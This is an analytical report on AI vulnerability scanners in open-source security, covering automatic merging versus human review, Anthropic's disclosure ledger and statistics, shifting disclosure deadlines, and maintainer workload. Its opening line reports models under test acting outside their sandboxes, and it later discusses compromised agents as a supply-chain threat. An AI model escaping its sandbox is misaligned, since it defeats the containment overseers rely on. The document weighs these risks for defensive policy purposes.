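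Models under test have at times acted outside their sandboxes, and TNW sees such incidents as a reason to give customers a model's results without access to the model itself. Anthropic restricts Mythos 5 this way in its partners' security products, where a user gets an alert or a suggested patch but can't ask the model to write an attack.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2026) recommends combining a sandbox with human approval for risky actions and a switch that stops the agent. Merging is a risky action that a sandbox can't contain, because a merged patch will eventually run on users' machines.

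### The case for merging automatically

Attackers may exploit a flaw while its patch waits for approval. OpenSSF cites a report by the security company CrowdStrike that attacks by adversaries using AI rose by 89% in a year. That supports acting quickly in general, but automatic merging could have prevented only the attacks that used a flaw for which a good patch was already waiting, and the figure doesn't show how many of those there were.

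There is better evidence that human review slows work down. Anthropic's engineers now ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Clinton writes that once most engineers were running several agents at a time, the team could work only as fast as people could review.

Human reviewers also miss bugs. Clinton estimates that Anthropic's current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chatbot site, and missed the rest. People probably approved that code, so the checks would have caught some bugs that human reviewers missed.

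The time automatic merging saves depends on what causes the delay. At curl, 41 of the 45 reports described real problems, and 11 were still waiting for a fix 13 days after they arrived. Stenberg writes that a few of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often somebody had to analyse the report and write the fix. Automatic merging would have saved little time on those reports.

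Approval can be quick when the patches are good and the maintainers are available. Hyrax reports that the maintainers of aiohttp, a Python library for web traffic, merged all eight fixes from one set of reports within hours. Automatic merging would have saved them little time. It would save more for a project whose only maintainer is away for a month, but that project might also have nobody to notice a bad patch.

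Faster merging can help attackers if releases don't speed up too. Merging a patch in an open-source project makes the fix public, and an attacker can study it to work out the flaw before users have the new version. To protect users sooner, an agent might also need permission to publish releases, which would leave even less time to catch a mistake.

### The case for keeping a person

The most direct reason to keep human approval is that many patches are wrong. In PatchBench, which leaves out the easiest cases, about four in ten of the patches that stopped the crash were still wrong, even for the best agents. OpenSSF advises developers to always require both automated tests and human review before merging.

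One of the 45 reports described curl's correct approach as a flaw and proposed replacing it with an inferior one. Stenberg says the replacement would have introduced the vulnerability the report warned about. Curl's tests might have caught the change, but OSS Scanner's cross-checking did not filter out the report. A second agent therefore can't reliably replace someone who knows the project.

An incomplete patch can do harm even if it makes the code no worse. The maintainers may close the report and stop looking, while the public change shows attackers where the flaw is. People also write incomplete patches, but someone who knows the code might ask whether other parts, such as the thumbnail code, need the same check.

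Accountability is harder to automate. OSS Scanner's terms leave the project responsible for what it merges and limit Anthropic's total liability to $1,000. An open-source project that merged the scanner's patches automatically would accept nearly all the risk of decisions none of its members had made. TNW reports that from 11 September 2026 the EU's Cyber Resilience Act also requires the organisations that look after open-source projects to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, although it exempts them from penalties. Reporting would be harder for an organisation if nobody there understood the patch.

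The risk of supply-chain attacks may be the strongest reason for caution. Many programs include code from the same few libraries, so an agent that could merge into those libraries would be a valuable target. Anthropic lists a malicious change from a compromised agent among the main threats to its own code, and open-source projects are more exposed because strangers can send them code, comments and bug reports. An agent that reads all of this and can also merge gives an attacker a possible route into every program that uses the library. If a person must approve each merge, an attack is still possible, but the attacker has to deceive the person as well as the model.

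The risk is smaller for a company that merges changes into its own online service. It controls the machines, can often reverse a bad change quickly, and suffers much of the harm if it decides wrongly. The maintainers of a library can also reverse a merge, but they can't recall copies already in other programs. Anthropic's experience with its own code is therefore weak evidence that widely used open-source projects could safely do the same.

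## How reports become released fixes

People still have to confirm many of the findings, accept the patches and publish the releases, and they work much more slowly than the agents that search for vulnerabilities. The best public evidence of this is Anthropic's dashboard.

### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws, or 12%. The table compares these figures with the ones Anthropic gave when it opened the dashboard in May. The May numbers for candidates and the two reporting routes come from Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, a critical review on VulnCheck's site.

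| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported after outside review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| All reports | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched upstream | 97 | 629 |

A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected flaw that a model produces. Six outside security firms try to reproduce the candidates, rate the severity of the real ones and write the reports. By November they had reviewed 6,376 candidates, 17% of the total, and judged 6,009 of those valid. Anthropic calls this human review the rate-limiting step.

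In June, Garrity estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to clear its list at its pace so far. A similar calculation from the growth between May and November gives more than four years. The second estimate is longer partly because Anthropic removed duplicate reports from its total, which makes its pace look slower than it was. Many candidates will also turn out to be false or trivial, so neither number is a forecast, but the list has clearly grown faster than people can work through it.

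Confirmed bugs can also go unreported. Anthropic had reported only 1,862 findings after outside review, less than a third of the number the reviewing firms had judged valid. Some of the others were already known to the projects, but Anthropic also writes that it has held back many confirmed bugs because it lacks the capacity to report them.

### What counts as valid

Anthropic counts a finding as valid if a firm confirms that the bug is real. This includes bugs that someone has already reported and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because the faulty code is hard to reach in normal use. Anthropic uses this definition because the firms judge each finding before the maintainers see the report.

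The resulting rate of 94.2% is good evidence that the models usually describe real bugs. As curl's rejections showed, it doesn't measure how often a maintainer gets something new and worth fixing. The rate also may not hold for the unreviewed candidates, since Anthropic prioritizes the most serious findings. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable, though slow, measure of impact.

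The count of reports has problems too. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the total fell between October and November because many reports were duplicates of Anthropic's other findings. This weakens VulnCheck's argument that the roughly 1,650 duplicates on the list came from other people finding the same flaws. Anthropic marks a ledger entry as a duplicate when it describes the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. Most of the increase therefore probably came from Anthropic finding the same bug more than once.

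However, other people find the same flaws. Garrity mentions an OpenSSL flaw that another company, AISLE, had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it.

About 63% of the reports went to maintainers without outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for the raw findings. Skipping this review gets reports to maintainers sooner, but they then have to do the checking that an outside firm would have done.

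### Why so few reports have led to patches

The 12% is low partly because many of the reports are recent. At least 69% of them arrived after 22 May. If a project takes four months to release a fix after receiving a report, nothing it received after early July could count as patched by 2 November.

Timing doesn't explain all of it, though. Suppose all 629 patches were for flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May. They would still cover only about 39% of the 1,596 reports sent by then, all of them more than five months old. The real share is probably lower, because some of the patches must have been for later reports. (Removing duplicates from the 1,596 would raise it somewhat.)

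Maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the reports, and at least 3,000 of those had no known patch, so unread email isn't the main reason reports go unpatched. Some of these reports will never need a patch, but for the rest, most of the work comes after a maintainer has read the report.

Maintainers have patched a larger share of the findings from AI Cyber Challenge systems, though there were far fewer of them. By Woeste's count, they had patched 58% of the 62 flaws that Fuzzing Brain's system found after the contest and 36% of the 25 that Team Atlanta found. Those systems produced about two findings per project, while Anthropic sent each project an average of seven or eight reports. Small batches are easier to deal with, and Wolf and Cochran describe GitHub and Microsoft cutting their pilot's findings to 99 for the same reason. Batch size is only one possible explanation, because the contest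 systems' findings may also have been older or easier to fix.

### The disclosure clock

A finder sets a deadline because a maintainer could otherwise leave a flaw unfixed for years while attackers look for it. Anthropic has used the customary 90 days, but will shorten most of its time limits for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, sets out the old and new limits:

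| Event | Old limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a high- or critical-severity flaw | 90 days | 30 days |
| Publishing any other flaw | 90 days | 45 days |
| Publishing a flaw that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |
| Turning to an outside coordinator if nobody replies | 30 days | 15 days |
| Releasing full technical details after a patch | 45 days | 30 days |

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives two reasons for changing its disclosure time limits. The old limits were based on the assumption that people would write fixes at human speed, but models can now help. They were also based on the assumption that nobody else was likely to find the same bug in the meantime, but Anthropic increasingly sees different parties find the same bugs.

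The first reason is weaker than the second. A model can draft a patch in minutes, but the November figures suggest that drafting doesn't delay most fixes. Anthropic accepts that the change may put more pressure on maintainers. It promises to include a patch or workaround where possible, and to agree on a manageable pace before sending many findings to one project.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* lets a maintainer who is making progress ask for a 14-day extension. If the two sides disagree about a flaw's severity, Anthropic will generally accept the maintainer's rating, so a maintainer who rates a flaw as medium instead of high gets 15 more days.

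Garrity found the earlier policy contradictory because Anthropic promised both to share details as soon as a patch was out and to wait 45 days before publishing full technical details. The new policy keeps both rules but shortens the wait to 30 days. The rules would be compatible if Anthropic announced the flaw when the patch appeared and held back the instructions for reproducing it.

The new deadlines don't cover findings that no person has reviewed. For those, OSS Scanner's 90-day clock starts only after validation. Zorz points out that Anthropic has not said which deadline the unreviewed findings will follow. Because most reports skip outside review, a large share of them may have no publication date. That protects projects from false public claims, but a real flaw could stay private and unfixed for a long time.

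Anthropic has not always kept to its deadlines. In June, Garrity counted ten findings that were past 90 days and still unpublished, and another 168 that would reach 90 days within a month. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that it was still holding overdue reports of serious flaws. It gave the affected maintainers another 30 days, after which it will publish the reports.

### Google's deadlines for Big Sleep

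Big Sleep's findings have followed the rules of Google Project Zero, which helped build it. Under a trial that Willis (2025) announced and Big Sleep joined, Google names the affected project and product within about a week of reporting a flaw. Google also gives the report date and the deadline, but no technical details.

The notice is for downstream developers, such as a phone maker whose software includes the picture viewer's caption code. It tells them to watch for the upstream fix.

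On 13 November 2026, Project Zero changed its deadlines for publishing flaws (Silvanovich, 2026, *Policy and Disclosure*). The team now publishes each flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a fix exists. This period falls to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Previously, if a vendor fixed a flaw before the deadline, the team waited 30 days after the fix so that users could install the update. If a vendor released a fix on day 80, the team would have published the details on day 110, but it now publishes them on day 90.

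Silvanovich doesn't mention Big Sleep, and Google doesn't seem to have said whether the new schedule applies to it. Google's company-wide policy sets a limit of 90 days, or less if the vendor releases a fix sooner. Big Sleep's findings therefore probably have a limit of about 90 days for now under either policy, but it is unclear whether that will fall to 60 in February.

The change is partly a response to the finders' own workload. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in software where it used to find a few a year. It often had to exchange several messages with a vendor to agree on whether a bug was fixed. Under the new rule, the decision to publish doesn't depend on whether the bug is fixed, so software can apply the deadline automatically.

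Google and Anthropic disagree about whether deadlines should depend on severity. Anthropic will give less serious flaws an extra 15 days, while Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much harm a flaw can do but not how likely attackers are to find it. Both positions are reasonable, and the choice depends on what the deadline is for. If maintainers can't fix everything in 30 days, Anthropic's policy at least helps them decide which flaws to fix first. Google's policy makes more sense if the aim is to get vendors to become able to fix everything quickly.

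### Proving a finding without revealing it

Anthropic uses a hash so that it can show later what it had found without helping attackers now. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a document. The same document always produces the same code, and changing one character of the document produces a completely different code. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the code to the document.

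The process has four steps:

1. Anthropic writes up the finding in a fixed format, including the project, the location of the flaw, a description, the steps to reproduce it and a hash of the PoV.
2. It calculates a hash of the whole document, using a standard method called SHA-3-512, and lists the hash in a public ledger.
3. After it has sent the report, it adds the severity ratings, the discovery date and the report's status to the entry.
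4. When the disclosure period ends, it names the project and the type of bug and releases the document. Anyone can then calculate the hash and compare it with the one in the ledger.

The format has to be strict because a single extra space would change the hash. An outsider can't realistically guess the document, since the guess would have to match every word of the description.

A matching hash proves that Anthropic has not rewritten the finding since posting the hash, but not that the flaw is real or that Anthropic found it first. The dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash appeared, so checking a date independently requires a saved copy of the ledger. Anthropic promises never to remove a hash, even for a finding it withdraws, which makes it harder to hide mistakes. The ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November.

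### What maintainers think of the reports

FFmpeg's developers were among the first to complain about the volume of security reports. In *fuzzer and security issues*, a post to the project's mailing list, Niedermayer (2025) counted 17 open vulnerabilities from OSS-Fuzz and noted that fully AI-generated reports were now arriving from Big Sleep. The stream of security issues was one reason FFmpeg 8.0 was late. Niedermayer gave no count for Big Sleep, so ordinary fuzzing may have caused most of the delay.

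The dispute became public that autumn, after Big Sleep found a bug in FFmpeg's code for a video format from a 1995 computer game. FFmpeg's developers fixed the bug, which affected the first 10 to 20 frames of the game's video, but called the report "CVE slop", referring to the catalogue that numbers published flaws. Rudra (2025), in *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"*, quotes them asking whether it was fair for trillion-dollar companies to search "people's hobby code" with AI and expect volunteers to fix it.

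A flaw in an obscure format can still be dangerous, because an attacker chooses which file to send and the victim doesn't need to own the game that used the format. TechSpot's *FFmpeg thanks Google for the bug reporting* reports that Dan Lorenc of Chainguard, a software security company, defended publishing such flaws as a public good, even if it temporarily gives maintainers more work. But FFmpeg objected mainly to who does that work, which Lorenc's argument doesn't address.

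FFmpeg was much friendlier to Anthropic in April 2026. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that the project thanked the company and pointed out that "there are real patches they sent". This is consistent with the earlier complaint, since this time the finder had done some of the repair. Google has also started attaching CodeMender's patches to OSS-Fuzz reports.

The reports have also improved. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation told Pogorelec in October 2026 that AI reports had been "appalling" about 18 months earlier. He now finds Anthropic's reports, including raw model output, as good as human-written ones and sometimes better.

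Better reports can still overwhelm a project. Nick Craig-Wood maintains rclone, a program for copying files to and from online storage. In comments that Willison (2026) quotes, he says that rclone received about 20 security reports through GitHub in its first ten years and then more than 40 in a single month. He says about 75% of the recent reports contained something that needed attention, so filtering out every bad one would remove only about a quarter of them. The project would still have roughly 30 or more to handle from that month, which is more than it received in its first ten years.

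Craig-Wood uses AI tools to sort the reports and draft fixes, but the work still takes a huge amount of time. Curl's maintainers have had similar trouble. In May, months before curl joined OSS Scanner, Willison (2026) described the pressure on them as unprecedented.

Delays also occur outside the projects. GitHub used to take two or three days to assign a CVE number to a flaw in rclone, but by August it was taking three or four weeks, so Craig-Wood publishes fixes before the number is assigned. Organisations that use CVE numbers to decide which updates are urgent could easily overlook these releases.

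Direct donations, unlike model credits, can pay for people's time. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* mentions $4 million in such donations to open-source security organisations, compared with $35 million in credits.

### When a public fix leads to an attack

An embargo, the period of secrecy before a flaw becomes public, protects users only if attackers don't learn about the flaw in the meantime. A fix that became visible a few days early used to matter less, because attackers needed skill and time to turn a patch into an attack. They had to compare the old code with the new, work out what the change prevented, and build an input that exploited the old version.

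Models are good at analyzing patches to work out how to attack the flaws they fix. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* warns that the time between a patch and a working attack is shrinking. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports a case where this happened without human involvement. Silvanovich considers it reasonable, though imperfect, to assume that attackers need no time to develop an attack from a patch.

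Many open-source projects discuss fixes in public before releasing them, which can alert attackers to the flaw. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, saw what looked like attempted attacks within about ten minutes of a patch being posted for discussion. Discussing such a fix normally takes a few days, and Madhavapeddy considers a release within a week or two reasonable. Similar automated requests are common on the web, so the timing could be a coincidence. But Madhavapeddy also showed that AI agents could find a flaw from a slight hint. One model refused the task, but another company's model did it.

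If a hint is enough for attackers to find a vulnerability, a project has to keep the fix private until it is ready, then merge and release it at almost the same moment. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Madhavapeddy's conclusion that projects need to patch and release faster. Working in private is a big change for projects that rely on public review, and it means fewer people check the patch before it reaches users. Because AI-written patches are often incomplete, having fewer reviewers could let more incomplete fixes through.

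The same reasoning explains why Google dropped its extra 30-day wait after a fix. If attackers can learn everything from the patch, keeping the write-up private gives users a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic still plans to wait 30 days after a patch before it publishes full details, to give users time to update. The wait is worth keeping only if some attackers need the write-up. Less capable attackers probably do, but neither company has published evidence on how many there are.

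### Would shorter embargoes help?

The argument for a shorter embargo is that an attacker may find the flaw independently. If the chance of that is 20% a month, it comes to about 49% over three months (1 − 0.8³), so a fix after one month avoids more than half of the risk. But the benefit depends on an earlier fix. If the maintainers still need three months, a 30-day deadline makes the details available to every attacker two months before the fix.

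A flaw in PHP, the language behind many of the world's websites, shows how much of the time people can take. Researchers at the security company Wiz found it with the help of AI models on 19 August 2026. They had confirmed it against two popular website systems, Drupal and WordPress, by 21 August. The timeline that Willison (2026) reproduces then slows down:

| Date | Event | Days since the report |
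|---|---|---|
| 24 August | Wiz reports the flaw to PHP's security team | 0 |
| 21 September | PHP acknowledges the report and starts on a coordinated fix | 28 |
| 21 October | PHP releases the fix, and the flaw becomes public | 58 |

Under a strict 30-day deadline, Wiz would have published on 23 September, two days after PHP acknowledged the report and four weeks before the fix. Even with Anthropic's 14-day extension, the deadline would have passed two weeks before the fix. A shorter deadline might have made PHP respond sooner, but it could also have exposed a huge number of websites.

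The embargo still failed. According to Willison (2026), exploits were circulating the night before the release because of a leak in the disclosure process. A leak becomes more likely the longer an embargo lasts and the more people it involves, so the case supports both sides.

Vendors told Project Zero that shortening the deadline immediately could expose unfixed flaws. They also worried that engineers would fix the bugs with the closest deadlines ahead of more serious ones, and that some vendors would stop trying if they couldn't meet the deadline. Google is therefore shortening its deadline in stages over about 14 months. Anthropic is shortening its deadline much faster, and the change applies to many volunteer projects that had not kept up with the old one.

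Silvanovich also encourages vendors to plan how to protect users without a patch, for example by temporarily switching off the affected feature. The picture viewer's maintainers could hide all captions for a few days. This would be semantically incorrect as a permanent patch, but it would give them time to write and review a proper fix.

### Reporting duties under EU law

Since September 2026, the EU Cyber Resilience Act has added to this work by requiring reports of flaws that attackers are exploiting. According to TNW, the organisations responsible for open-source projects must also keep a cybersecurity policy and cooperate with the authorities that supervise products on the EU market.

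Under the reporting duty, a project with 50 unfixed findings from an AI scanner has nothing to report until somebody exploits one of them. If attackers become faster at turning findings and patches into attacks, projects will have to report more of their current backlog. At a small project, the person who has to give the authorities the facts may also be the one trying to finish the fix.
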